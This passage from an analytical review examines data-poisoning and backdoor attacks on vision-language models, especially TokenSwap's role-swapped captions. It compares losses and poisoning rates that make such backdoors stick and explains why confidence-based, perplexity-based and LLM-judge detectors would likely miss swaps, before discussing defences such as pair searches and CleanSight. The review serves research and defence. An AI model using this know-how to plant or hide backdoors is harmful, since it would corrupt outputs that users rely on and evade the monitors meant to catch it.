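The average gain over all four models is about 30 points, but most of it comes from LLaMA-3.1, which gained 71 points while the others gained between 12 and 21. The 83.0 per cent improvement that the paper highlights is also from LLaMA-3.1, where the ASR for the Shakespearean style rose from 11 to 94 per cent.

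The "cf" column undermines the researchers' explanation. With this obvious trigger, the ordinary loss taught the backdoor almost perfectly, even though the added sentence was the same and the answers were just as long. A short target in a long answer therefore can't have been much of an obstacle by itself. The style triggers were harder because the model had to recognise a diffuse property of the request, so the extra terms seem mainly to have made up for a faint trigger. Even with these terms, the ASR never exceeded 61 per cent when the trigger was simply that GPT-3.5 had reworded the request, and the terms raised it by at most 10.5 points.

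The effect on clean inputs was mixed. With the two terms, the added sentence appeared more often after clean requests in seven of the 24 combinations of model and style, five of them on LLaMA-3.1. The largest rise was in the legal style, from 1 to 13 per cent. On Phi-4 and DeepSeek-14B, these false activations usually became less common. No experiment tested either term alone, so it isn't known whether the second term prevented false activations or how much of the ASR gain came from the first.

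The average gain of 30 points may also be too high. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each model and trigger, apparently with both terms. The average ASR for the styles was 82 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the main results. For the informal style on LLaMA-3.1, it was 49 per cent instead of 90.5. If the runs with the ordinary loss were typical, the average gain would be closer to 22 points. Their ASR may also have been unusually high, but the paper doesn't include repeats of those runs.

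### Losses over the whole answer

Lyu developed two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that insert a fixed sentence into an otherwise normal caption. Their additional losses mainly protect the rest of the caption. TrojVLM adds a semantic-preservation loss, which compares the predicted and reference answers as vectors that represent their meaning and penalises the model when they differ. This discourages the model from learning the inserted sentence at the expense of a sensible description.

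VLOOD assumes the attacker has no access to the victim's training data and must use unrelated pictures. One term in its loss keeps the model's predictions on clean inputs close to those of an unpoisoned copy, and another keeps the meaning of poisoned answers close to their targets. VLOOD also replaces the fixed factor λ that balances clean and poisoned examples with a weight that shifts during training towards whichever group needs more emphasis, so that neither the backdoor nor the normal behaviour dominates.

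None of these losses treats a changed word differently from the other words. If a loss term compares meaning by averaging the vectors of all the words in a caption, even swapping two words has no effect on it. "A dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" have the same average, so the term doesn't favor either caption.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods by retraining them on TokenSwap's swapped captions. They did the same with two attacks that originally replaced the whole answer: MABA, which places its trigger in important parts of the input, and VL-Trojan, which learns its trigger and is meant to separate triggered pictures from clean ones inside the model. All the runs used BLIP-2 and Flickr8k. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones.

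| Method | ASR | BLEU on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 81.25% | 14.76 |
| TrojVLM | 80.47% | 14.76 |
| MABA | 79.69% | 12.92 |
| VLOOD | 0% | 4.76 |
| VL-Trojan | 0% | 4.22 |
| ATW loss | 91.41% | 12.79 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that their loss works better because it emphasizes the swapped tokens. They say TrojVLM and VLOOD constrain every token, which limits how well the model can learn a swap that varies from caption to caption. They also say MABA, VLOOD and VL-Trojan were designed on the assumption that the target is fixed.

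This explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well. If constraining every token made the swap hard to learn, TrojVLM should have done clearly worse than the ordinary loss, but it did worse by only one picture out of 128. Its other scores are also close to the ordinary loss's, so its extra term probably had very little influence on the finished model. MABA, which the researchers call ineffective for their purpose, was only two pictures behind.

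The two zeros point to a more general problem than a failure to learn the swap, because the models poisoned with VLOOD and VL-Trojan had also become much worse at ordinary captions. An unpoisoned BLIP-2 had a BLEU score of 13.64 on the same clean pictures, about three times as high as either model's score. Zhang and colleagues ran the rival attacks with the settings from the attacks' original papers, in which the targets were fixed sentences or whole answers. Those settings may not suit the new data. But they tuned their own loss on this task, trying a range of values of α and γ.

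A second study gives further reason to doubt the zero for VLOOD. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) also adapted TrojVLM and VLOOD to a task where the target answer depends on the picture. VLOOD worked in all of their tests and was often the second-best method. On BLIP-2, it scored 63.1 per cent on one question-answering dataset, against 65.5 for ordinary training on the same data. So VLOOD doesn't always fail when the targets vary. The most important comparison for TokenSwap is still with the ordinary loss, because the failed runs are weak evidence about whether the rival methods could have learned the swap.

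### A second model as teacher

Phantasia uses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Its backdoor makes the model answer a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the one the user asked. In the captioning tests, the hidden request was for an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. The trigger was faint noise over the whole picture. The backdoored answers vary with the picture, as TokenSwap's do, but they have little in common with the clean answers, so the task does not test near-identical text.

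Tran and Nguyen start with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. They train the teacher on clean examples and on triggered pictures paired with the hidden question and its correct answer. This task is fairly easy to learn because the teacher sees the question it has to answer. They then freeze the teacher and train the student, which sees the triggered picture with the user's ordinary question but has to answer the hidden one.

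The student's loss has three parts. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss on clean and poisoned examples. The second penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each part of the picture contributes to the output. The third compares their next-token probabilities at every position:

$$\ell_{\text{output}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_k^{\text{teacher}}}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_k^{\text{student}}}{\tau}\right)\right).$$

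Here $z_k$ is the list of scores for all tokens at position *k*, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The temperature τ, which Tran and Nguyen set to 5, flattens both sets so that less likely tokens also affect the loss. The student can learn from the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, while the ordinary loss provides only one correct token at each position.

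The results below are for BLIP, a smaller predecessor of BLIP-2. Tran and Nguyen base their ASR on how closely an output matches a reference answer in meaning, so the figures can't be compared with the share of swapped captions.

| Training | Captioning (Flickr8k) | Question answering (OKVQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.89% | 72.66% |
| Teacher's attention only | 14.95% | 69.54% |
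| Teacher's output only | 15.91% | 71.77% |
| Both | 20.42% | 73.07% |
| No teacher, but examples with the hidden question | 18.61% | 71.97% |

Distillation gave the best score on both tasks, beating ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.4 points in question answering but by 5.5 points in captioning. Mixing in examples that state the hidden question achieved about two thirds of the captioning gain (last row), and this needs different data but no teacher or special loss.

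Ordinary fine-tuning had already taught the basic behaviour. Every method scored 100 per cent in a separate check of whether captions of triggered pictures followed the hidden request. Distillation improved how closely the slogans matched the reference slogans. The gain also depended heavily on the hidden question. In captioning tests with six other questions, distillation's lead over the next-best method ranged from 1 to 23 points and was largest when the question asked for the biggest object in the picture.

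Nobody seems to have used distillation to teach a swap, but unlike focal loss on every token, it might direct training to the decisive word without a token mask. A teacher model would first have to learn the swap. Suppose it could already write "a cat chases a dog" for a triggered picture. The output term would be large at the first noun, where teacher and student disagree, and small at the articles and the verb, where they mostly agree. An adjective such as "brown" might have a low probability in both models, but it would add little to the term if the two probabilities were similar.

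Like the ATW loss, this method requires a malicious provider. It also requires holding two models in memory during training, which is why Tran and Nguyen say they tested the alternatives that use less memory.

### Choosing the examples

A data poisoner can't use any of these losses but can choose which examples to poison. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) rank the candidates by how much the trigger itself contributes to the attacker's answer. They first train their own scoring model for a few passes through the data. For each candidate program, they measure how strongly this model supports the attacker's answer with the trigger present, then measure again after neutralising the trigger, for example by masking an inserted line of code or restoring an ordinary variable name. A large difference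 shows that the trigger, rather than some other feature of the program, is moving the model towards the answer.

They keep the higher-scoring candidates, refill the pool with new ones and repeat. The victim then trains on the poisoned data with an ordinary loss.

One of their tasks was to decide whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, poisoning the examples they selected gave an ASR of 70.7 per cent for one kind of inserted code and 73.9 per cent for another. The task has only two possible answers, and an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer about 56 per cent of the time, so the actual gains were 14.0 and 18.1 points. Randomly chosen examples gained only 3.9 and 2.4 points, so the choice of examples clearly mattered at this very low rate. The advantage shrank as the number of poisoned examples grew.

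The method can also handle generated text. For code repair, Lee and colleagues measure support by the average log-probability of the tokens in the attacker's answer. Their selection beat random selection in all 15 settings. The ASR fell by at most 3 points when the victim's model and the scoring model had different architectures, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model the victim will train.

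All the targets were fixed, either one label or one piece of replacement code. A swap would be harder to score as well as to train. If the trigger raised the log-probability of the first misplaced noun by 3 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 0.25 in a 12-token caption but by only 0.015 in a 200-token answer. The score is therefore diluted in the same way as the ordinary loss. The scoring model also couldn't identify useful examples until it had begun to learn the swap.

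Attackers can also just poison more examples. Zhang and colleagues tried this with BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, using the ATW loss throughout:

| Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75.00% |
| 30% | 83.59% |
| 50% | 91.41% |
| 70% | 92.97% |
| 90% | 92.97% |

If the rates refer to the 3,000 suitable captions, the first row corresponds to about 300 poisoned captions. At that rate, the weighted loss gave a lower ASR than the 81.25 per cent that the ordinary loss reached at a rate of 50 per cent, so the extra weight did not make up for the missing examples. Adding more poisoned captions beyond 50 per cent hardly raised the ASR. Lee and colleagues found that careful selection helps most when poisoned examples are scarce, so the lower rates are the natural place to test it on swaps. TokenSwap, however, chooses its captions at random from the suitable ones.

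### Weighting edits when there is no trigger

As in grammar correction, *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gave changed tokens extra weight, this time to train vision-language models to make fewer false claims about pictures. People corrected the false parts of about 1,400 model-written answers and left the rest unchanged. Each original and its correction formed a pair, much like a poisoned example and its clean counterpart, except that here the edited version was the true one.

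The researchers used preference training, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. To emphasise the corrections, they scored an answer *y* as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j\in\text{unchanged}}\log p_j+\gamma\sum_{j\in\text{changed}}\log p_j\right],$$

where γ is greater than 1 and *N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. This γ is a constant weight, unlike the exponent in the ATW loss. The method reduced the base model's rate of false claims by 34.8 per cent, and the results were worse when the team used preference training without the extra weight.

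Preference training already removes some of the dilution. Its usual loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so the words before the first correction cancel out. The weight still helped, which is modest evidence in favour of emphasising edits. The corrections also varied from picture to picture, as swapped nouns do.

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) used a stricter mask for code. Its method, SVEN, learns from pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small sets of vectors, one that steers the model towards secure code and one towards insecure code. The language-modelling loss applies only to the code that the fix changed, as does a contrastive term that makes the two sets of vectors favour different versions. On the unchanged code, another term keeps the predictions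 close to the original model's.

A 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote secure code 59.1 per cent of the time without the vectors, 92.3 per cent with the first set and 36.8 per cent with the second. He and Vechev also tried treating every token in the program as changed, which gave the weakest control over security of the masks they compared. Only the mask differed in that comparison, so it is better evidence that the mask helps than the percentages above are.

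The model didn't have to learn when to apply the edit in either case. RLHF-V's corrected answers were always preferable, and SVEN's user selects the behaviour by choosing a set of vectors. These results support using extra weight to counter dilution, but a TokenSwap model must also learn to write the edited version only when it detects a patch. The closest evidence on that part of the task comes from BadStyle, where adding weight to the target text helped with faint triggers but sometimes made the backdoor fire when no trigger was present.

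## The trade-off between stealth and attack strength

Zhang and colleagues call TokenSwap stealthy mainly because its answers look normal. Researchers also call an attack stealthy when its poisoned data pass inspection, its trigger goes unseen, or the model's weights show no trace of tampering. Each kind of stealth hides the attack from different people, and an attack can have one kind without the others.

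| Kind of stealth | Who might notice | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone who reviews the dataset | Captions name the right objects, but many photographs appear twice with contradictory captions |
| Trigger | Someone who sees the input | A visible patch of noise, by default |
| Output | A user or filter that reads the answer | Right objects, wrong roles |
| Weights | Someone who examines the finished model | The researchers report no search for traces |

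Stealthy data matter a great deal to a data poisoner, whose examples may have to get past a reviewer, but little to a malicious provider, whose customers receive the model and not the training set.

Image classifiers provide the best evidence that these qualities do not always go together. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on four datasets. The table shows five of the attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5 per cent of the training pictures poisoned. "Separation" measures how far triggered and clean pictures form distinct groups inside the model, from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully apart). "Channel influence" is an upper bound on how strongly any single internal channel can affect later layers, and a high value may mean that the backdoor sits in a few identifiable places. A clean model had a channel influence of 6.09.

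| Attack | Change to the picture (mean squared error × 1,000) | Separation | Channel influence | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.64 | 0.507 | 6.59 | 100% |
| BppAttack | 0.09 | 0.500 | 9.42 | 99.8% |
| Narcissus | 32.5 | 0.491 | 7.37 | 100% |
| Grond | 0.86 | 0.435 | 3.60 | 92.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 15.1 | 0.254 | 10.7 | 30.1% |

BppAttack's trigger changes the picture about 30 times less than the BadNets patch, yet triggered pictures are almost as distinct from clean ones in the model's internal representations. Narcissus keeps the correct label on every poisoned picture, which helps the data pass inspection, but its trigger is the most conspicuous of the five. It also uses a weaker version of the trigger in the training data than in the attack itself, so the data and the trigger can differ in visibility even within a single attack.

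Adap-Patch has the lowest separation and by far the lowest ASR. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a weak backdoor can look stealthy simply because the model never learned it. When they cut BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5 to 0.3 per cent on another dataset, a second measure of separation fell from 1.34 to 0.04, but the ASR also fell from 74 to 1 per cent.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that defences that work on a model's parameters could easily mitigate leading "stealthy" attacks, including some in which the attacker controls the supply of the model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a TokenSwap model on clean data, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. They don't report searching the weights for traces of the attack. They argue that clustering a model's internal vectors would fail against TokenSwap, because a swapped caption and a true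 one have nearly the same vector. But that argument covers only the captions. A backdoored model has to treat patched pictures differently from clean ones, so something inside it must respond to the patch, and a defender might be able to find that.

### Detectors that look for confident or repeated text

The claim that TokenSwap's outputs are hard to detect rests partly on a score called minimum-*k* perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model gives its own words a high probability. The score uses only the *k* tokens with the lowest perplexity, which are the ones the model was surest of:

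$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i\in M_k}\log p_i\Bigr),$$

where $M_k$ is the set of those *k* tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token *i*. This is 1 divided by the product of the *k* probabilities. With *k* = 3, probabilities of 0.99 each give a score of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give 1.63. A score very close to 1 suggests that the model is reciting something it has memorised.

Zhang and colleagues report plots in which the score clearly separates triggered outputs from clean ones for two fixed-target attacks, VLOOD and MABA, but not for TokenSwap. This supports their view that varied targets avoid the overconfidence of memorised text. It is weaker evidence that swapped captions look normal in general, because the score discards the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and these may well include the misplaced "cat" in "a cat chases a dog".

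*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies a stricter confidence test. The researchers observed that a backdoored text model generates each token of its target with very high confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock". In ordinary text, the top probability eventually drops because several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard raises an alarm when ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99, and restarts the count whenever a token falls short.

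They attribute the pattern to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10 per cent of 10,000 examples and trains for three passes, the model sees the target 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ConfGuard caught an average of 97.0 to 99.4 per cent of triggered outputs, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 1.7 to 7.8 per cent of clean ones. With a Qwen model, the false alarm rate on one dataset averaged nearly 19 per cent, possibly because the model had seen similar questions in its original training.

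All of ConfGuard's tests used fixed targets, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. A swapped caption has no such fixed text, and in a 12-token sentence, one uncertain noun in the middle prevents a run of ten confident tokens. ConfGuard would therefore probably miss most swaps, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Repetition is also visible in the training data. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) describes a filter for datasets. The filter marks an example as suspicious if any sentence in its answer shares too few word sequences with a small reference model's answer. It then turns the suspicious answers into TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data. Answers that contain the same malicious phrase, such as "Get out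 of my way!", end up close together, while clean answers are scattered. The filter keeps the most scattered group of suspicious answers and discards the other groups.

In the main tests on translation and question answering, the filter removed 95.9 to 99.8 per cent of the poisoned examples and practically no clean ones. Models trained on the remaining data had an ASR of zero. On datasets with no poison, the filter removed between 0.04 and 9.4 per cent of the examples.

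Swapped captions violate both of its assumptions. If the reference model generated "a dog chases a cat", the swapped caption would share three of its four two-word sequences with that answer, so it wouldn't look suspicious. TF-IDF in its usual form ignores word order, so the swapped caption and the true one have the same vector.

Tran and Nguyen adapted two older detectors to vision-language models. ONION-R looks for words that don't belong. For each word $s_i$ in an output *s*, it computes

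$$F_i=\text{PPL}(s)-\text{PPL}(s\text{ without }s_i),$$

where PPL is the perplexity of the sentence. A large positive $F_i$ means that the sentence becomes more natural without the word. The original method, ONION, struggled with inserted phrases of several words. In "A dog chases a cat. Fly with Sunny Air.", for instance, deleting "Sunny" leaves the rest of the advertisement in place. ONION-R therefore keeps deleting high-scoring words until the scores resemble those of an ordinary sentence. It cut TrojVLM's ASR from 98.2 to 1.8 per cent and VLOOD's from 93.2 to 2.9 per cent.

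STRIP-P blends the input picture with other pictures and measures how much the perplexity of the answer varies. If the attack has a fixed target, the model still produces it after blending, so the perplexity stays low and steady. The method separated nearly all triggered pictures from clean ones for two earlier attacks.

ONION-R didn't detect Phantasia, the attack that answers a hidden question, and deleted none of its words. STRIP-P missed the attack when the hidden question called for the same kind of answer as the user's request, but caught it when a request for a caption produced an answer as short as "A house". So an answer that varies with the picture can still be detectable by its form. TokenSwap's answers have the form of ordinary captions, and deleting one word can't repair a swap, so TokenSwap would probably pass both tests.

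### Asking a language model to judge the captions

A more direct test is to ask a capable model whether a caption seems wrong. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge outputs from TokenSwap and two fixed-target attacks, giving it different amounts of information. The table shows how many backdoored captions it flagged, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Information for the judge | TokenSwap | TrojVLM (inserted text) | MABA (replaced answer) |
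|---|---|---|---|
| The caption alone | 15.71% (2.86%) | 97.14% (2.86%) | 100% (3.14%) |
| Also a human-written caption | 57.14% (11.43%) | 100% (7.14%) | 97.14% (4.29%) |
| Also a description of the backdoor | 100% (1.72%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The TokenSwap paper describes the caption-only test as the realistic one and concludes that the attack is almost undetectable in practice. But the published prompt for that test contains only the caption text and doesn't mention a picture, whereas the paper reports uploading the picture when using GPT-4o-mini to measure ASR. It therefore seems very likely that the judge never saw the picture in the caption-only test.

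Without the picture, nobody could know whether the dog or the cat was doing the chasing. The captions that the judge flagged were probably odd in themselves, like "a grass is eating horse". The result shows that most swapped captions are plausible sentences, but it doesn't show that a defender would miss them, because anyone who runs a captioning system has the user's picture and could give it to the judge. The researchers don't report a test in which the judge gets the picture but no human-written caption, which would be much closer to real use.

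The 57 per cent figure may also be too low. The test prompted GPT-4o-mini to accept minor differences from the human-written caption and to look for content that was unrelated, inconsistent or implausible. All the objects in a swapped caption are related to the scene. A judge given the same information but asked about who does what to whom might have caught many more swapped captions.

No TokenSwap model swapped the roles in every triggered picture, so the 100 per cent score in the last row implies that the researchers had picked out successful swaps beforehand. If they used GPT-4o-mini to pick them, a perfect score was almost inevitable.

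Most of the rates fit a test on 70 captions. If there were 70, the judge flagged 11 swapped captions (15.71 per cent) when given only the text, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 26 per cent. Even at 15.71 per cent, repeated use makes detection more likely. If the judge's decisions are independent, ten swapped captions have about an 18 per cent chance of all passing, compared with 75 per cent for ten clean ones. But a defender would need to know which ten to check, and triggered pictures may be a tiny part of what a system receives.

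### The price in strength

These detectors rely on the same repetition that makes a fixed target easy to learn. If an attacker varies the altered words from caption to caption, the backdoor becomes harder to detect but also harder for the model to learn.

Attacks with fixed targets usually have high attack success rates (ASRs) when no defence is applied. TrojVLM and VLOOD had ASRs above 90 per cent in Tran and Nguyen's experiments. Chen and colleagues poisoned 1 to 5 per cent of a text model's training examples with a fixed phrase and got ASRs of 80 to 99 per cent. Zhang and colleagues cite an ASR of 97 per cent for MABA at a poisoning rate of 0.2 per cent.

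Ordinary training on swaps did much worse, even with far more poison. With half of the suitable captions poisoned, the ASR averaged 65 per cent over all 15 combinations of model and photograph collection. Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the models, reached 45 per cent on Flickr30k. The closest published comparison is *BackdoorVLM*, in which the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 learned a fixed refusal almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. When trained on swaps, the same model swapped roles on only 68 to 84 per cent of triggered pictures. The triggers and training data also differed, so the subtler answer does not explain all of that gap.

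Some of the shortfall may come from the test pictures rather than from poor learning. If a model describes a picture as "a man sitting on a bench", the caption has no direct object to swap, so it can't count as a success. Backdoors that produce a refusal or an advertisement avoid this problem because they work on any picture. Zhang and colleagues filtered their training captions for a subject and a direct object, but don't state whether they also filtered the test pictures. If they didn't, even a perfect backdoor would have scored below 100 per cent.

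The same limit restricts what an attacker can achieve. A swap can't insert a link or a slogan, and it doesn't change the description of a picture of one sleeping dog. It suits an attacker who wants to corrupt descriptions unnoticed, a narrower aim than making a model say whatever the attacker likes.

Adding more poisoned examples can restore some of the lost strength. In the BLIP-2 tests described earlier, raising the poisoning rate from 10 to 50 per cent lifted the ASR from 75 to 91 per cent. The extra poisoned examples did no visible damage to the model. It swapped no roles in clean pictures at any poisoning rate, and the word overlap between its clean captions and human-written ones stayed within one point. An attacker who owns the dataset therefore has little reason to keep the poisoning rate low.

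Most data poisoners don't own the dataset. They slip examples into a collection that other people assemble, and would struggle to control one in ten of the suitable captions, let alone half. An attacker who publishes a whole poisoned collection, as in *CBV*, can choose any poisoning rate but has to hope that nobody checks the data. I have found no figures for what real poisoners manage, so this is my judgement based on the access each attacker would have.

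The lowest poisoning rate in the TokenSwap experiments probably required only about 300 swapped captions, which is a smaller obstacle for an attacker than the percentage suggests. But the experiments don't show whether 300 swaps would still work among hundreds of thousands of clean captions.

### Does the extra weight relax the trade-off?

In one sense, the weighted loss clearly avoids the trade-off. It raised the average ASR over the 15 combinations from 65 to 79 per cent with the same captions and trigger, so the poisoned data looked no different to a reviewer and the patch was no easier to see.

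An attacker could also use the gain from the weighted loss to poison fewer examples. With BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, the weighted loss reached an ASR of 83.59 per cent at a poisoning rate of 30 per cent, about the same as the ordinary loss's 81.25 per cent at a rate of 50 per cent. That is roughly 900 poisoned captions instead of 1,500. The two scores differ by only about three test pictures, so this is a very rough estimate of the reduction.

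This reduction in data would help a data poisoner most, since they have to get every example past other people, but a data poisoner can't change the loss. A malicious provider can change it, but has little need to use less data because no customer will see the data. For the provider, then, the weighting makes the backdoor stronger but adds very little secrecy to the data.

The weight may make the model more confident in the changed words, and several detectors check for unusual confidence. The adaptive form limits this risk because the extra weight fades as the model learns a word. With the earlier illustrative settings, the weight is only 1.0004 at a probability of 0.99, the confidence level that ConfGuard checks for.

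Zhang and colleagues provide one direct comparison. They used minimum-*k* perplexity as a filter on the smaller LLaVA model, trained on Flickr8k:

| Training loss | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.59% | 74.85% | 8.7 |
| Weighted | 89.06% | 81.33% | 7.7 |

The weighted backdoor lost slightly less, so this test gives no evidence that the weight made it easier to detect. A difference of one point is about one picture in a test of 128, which is too small to support a conclusion by itself. The researchers also don't say whether an output that the filter blocks counts as a failed attack or is excluded from the total.

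The test was very unlikely to reveal any added exposure, because the weight acts on the changed words while the score uses only the words the model was most confident about. If training raised the probability of a misplaced noun from 0.4 to 0.7 and three other words were already at 0.95, the score with *k* = 3 would not change. A better test would compare confidence at the first misplaced noun in models with the same ASR, since a backdoor that fires less often will also seem stealthier.

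The judge test doesn't allow this comparison, because it has no separate results for swaps learned with the ordinary loss. A successful swap reads much the same whichever loss was used in training, so the weight probably doesn't make any one caption more suspicious. But it does produce more swapped captions, which gives users and filters more chances to detect a problem.

The weighted loss clearly requires an attacker to have more access, because only someone who runs the training can use it, and a customer usually knows who that is.

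## What defenders can do

A defender's options depend on whether they have access to the training data, the model's inputs, or its weights. A company that fine-tunes a model on a downloaded dataset has all three. A customer who buys a finished model has the inputs and the weights, but usually not the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tried five defences against TokenSwap besides the perplexity filter. The scores without a defence match those of the smaller LLaVA model on Flickr8k. The last column gives the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between human-written captions and the weighted model's captions of clean pictures.

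| Defence | ASR, ordinary loss | ASR, weighted loss | Word overlap on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.59% | 89.06% | 42.2 |
| Blurring the picture | 78.50% | 82.18% | 38.3 |
| ZIP (image purification) | 69.12% | 71.33% | 19.4 |
| IBD-PSC (input detection) | 71.40% | 75.92% | 41.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 44.68% | 68.90% | 46.0 |
| BYE (data cleaning) | 49.77% | 56.15% | 45.1 |

None of the defenses came close to removing the backdoor. But most were designed for image classifiers or fixed targets, and some do badly even against the attacks they were designed for.

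### Searching the training data

BYE discards fine-tuning examples where the model's attention is abnormally concentrated on a small part of the picture, then retrains the model on the rest.

A filter of this kind has to catch nearly all the poisoned captions. In the BLIP-2 tests, a fifth of the default number still gave an ASR of 75 per cent, so a filter that found four out of five swapped captions might not help much. When retraining, the defender can at least use an ordinary loss, which removes the attacker's extra weight. The TokenSwap paper doesn't say whether its BYE test used an ordinary loss for retraining, so the six-point gap between the two losses is hard to interpret.

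TokenSwap uses pairs of poisoned examples and clean counterparts, so a more direct search would look for these pairs, though this proposal is untested. A defender could give every picture a fingerprint that a small patch barely changes, group pictures with similar fingerprints, and compare their captions. A program can find captions that use the same words in a different order by sorting each caption's words alphabetically. Both "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" become "a a cat chases dog", so the program doesn't need to understand either sentence.

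Defenders can search the training set for pairs of captions that describe the same picture and are identical except that the nouns have swapped places. Repeated pictures are normal, because Flickr8k, Flickr30k and MSCOCO all have five captions per picture, but two people will very rarely write such a pair. The default TokenSwap training set probably contains about 1,500 of them, so even a search that missed most would expose the attack.

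The search works only if both versions of the photograph are in the data. It is also useless against a malicious provider who keeps the training set private or hands over a clean one instead.

### Checking inputs and answers

ZIP blurs the picture and removes its colour to destroy the trigger, then restores the lost content with an image-generating model. TokenSwap's attack success rate was still about 70 per cent after ZIP, with either loss. ZIP also cut the word overlap of clean captions by more than half. Blurring alone did less damage to the captions, but it hardly affected the backdoor.

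ZIP is also weak against backdoors other than swaps. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on LLaVA models with a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal. With a patch trigger, the attack success rate after purification was still 69 per cent on one set of questions and 74 per cent on another. With a trigger blended over the whole picture, it was 91 and 97 per cent.

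IBD-PSC, which was designed for image classifiers, amplifies some of the model's parameters and flags inputs whose predicted label stays the same, since backdoor predictions tend to be unusually stable. A swapped caption has no single label to track, which may be why the attack success rate stayed above 70 per cent with this method too.

A newer method, CleanSight, changes the model's attention to the picture rather than the picture itself. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that altering the pixels barely weakened a fixed-target backdoor in LLaVA. Spreading the model's attention evenly over the picture stopped the backdoor from working, even though the trigger was still there. In the middle layers of such models, the picture normally receives much less attention than the text. A trigger sharply raises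 the picture's share, and the extra attention goes to the area with the trigger.

CleanSight measures this shift in a few middle layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. For every head, the method calculates

$$s=\frac{\text{attention to image tokens}}{\text{attention to the user's instruction}}.$$

It then compares all these ratios with their usual values on a small set of clean examples:

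$$d=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of ratio *i* on the clean examples. If *d* is higher than for, say, 99 per cent of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the input as triggered. It finds the image tokens that receive abnormally high attention from any head and blocks attention to them in all later layers. The model still answers, but largely without the information from the patch.

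The appendix to the CleanSight paper reports that the method cut the ASR from 100 per cent to zero for a patch trigger in LLaVA, including when only 1 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. It did the same in Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. However, none of the six attacks in the experiments is a swap. In four, the model replaces its whole answer with "You have been hacked lol.", and in the other two it inserts that phrase into a normal answer.

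CleanSight might still stop a swap, since a model that can't attend to the patch shouldn't exchange the nouns. But it may not detect the attack. A model that swaps roles has to find the dog and the cat as well as the trigger, so its attention may look more normal than that of a model that writes a fixed phrase and can ignore everything but the trigger. Detection could also depend on when attention is measured, because a swapped caption often starts with the same word as the true one and doesn't depend on the trigger until the first noun.

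Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for this concern in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. When they tested CleanSight on 512 pictures, it stopped every attack in which the fixed phrase replaced the caption, but 11.7 per cent of attacks still succeeded when the phrase was inserted into a normal caption. They attribute the difference to a weaker attention anomaly when the phrase is inserted. A swap changes even less of the caption than an insertion does.

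Rong and colleagues instead replace the user's question with random tokens and ask the model again, in a method called Trap on Text. If the two answers share a phrase and the model's confidence hardly changes, they conclude that a trigger in the picture is controlling the answer. The method cut the attack success rate to 0.3 per cent or less for fixed refusals, and to less than 5 per cent when the attacker used several paraphrases of the refusal.

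Those tests used questions whose answers depend on the wording. In captioning, the instruction is nearly always the same, and a clean model that has learned to describe every picture might do so even when the instruction is nonsense. Trap on Text could then raise many false alarms, while a swapped caption would look no more suspicious than a true one.

Altering the picture may work better for swaps, but only if the change hides the trigger. With the weighted loss, blurring left 82 per cent of the attacks working, so the captions would usually contain the same error before and after blurring. A defender could instead cover one region of the picture at a time and generate a new caption each time. Covering the patch should change "a cat chases a dog" back to "a dog chases a cat". Covering part of a clean picture might remove one of the animals from the caption, but it should rarely reverse their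 roles.

This check is also untested. It might need a dozen or more extra captions per picture, and it wouldn't work for a trigger that covers the whole picture, such as blended noise.

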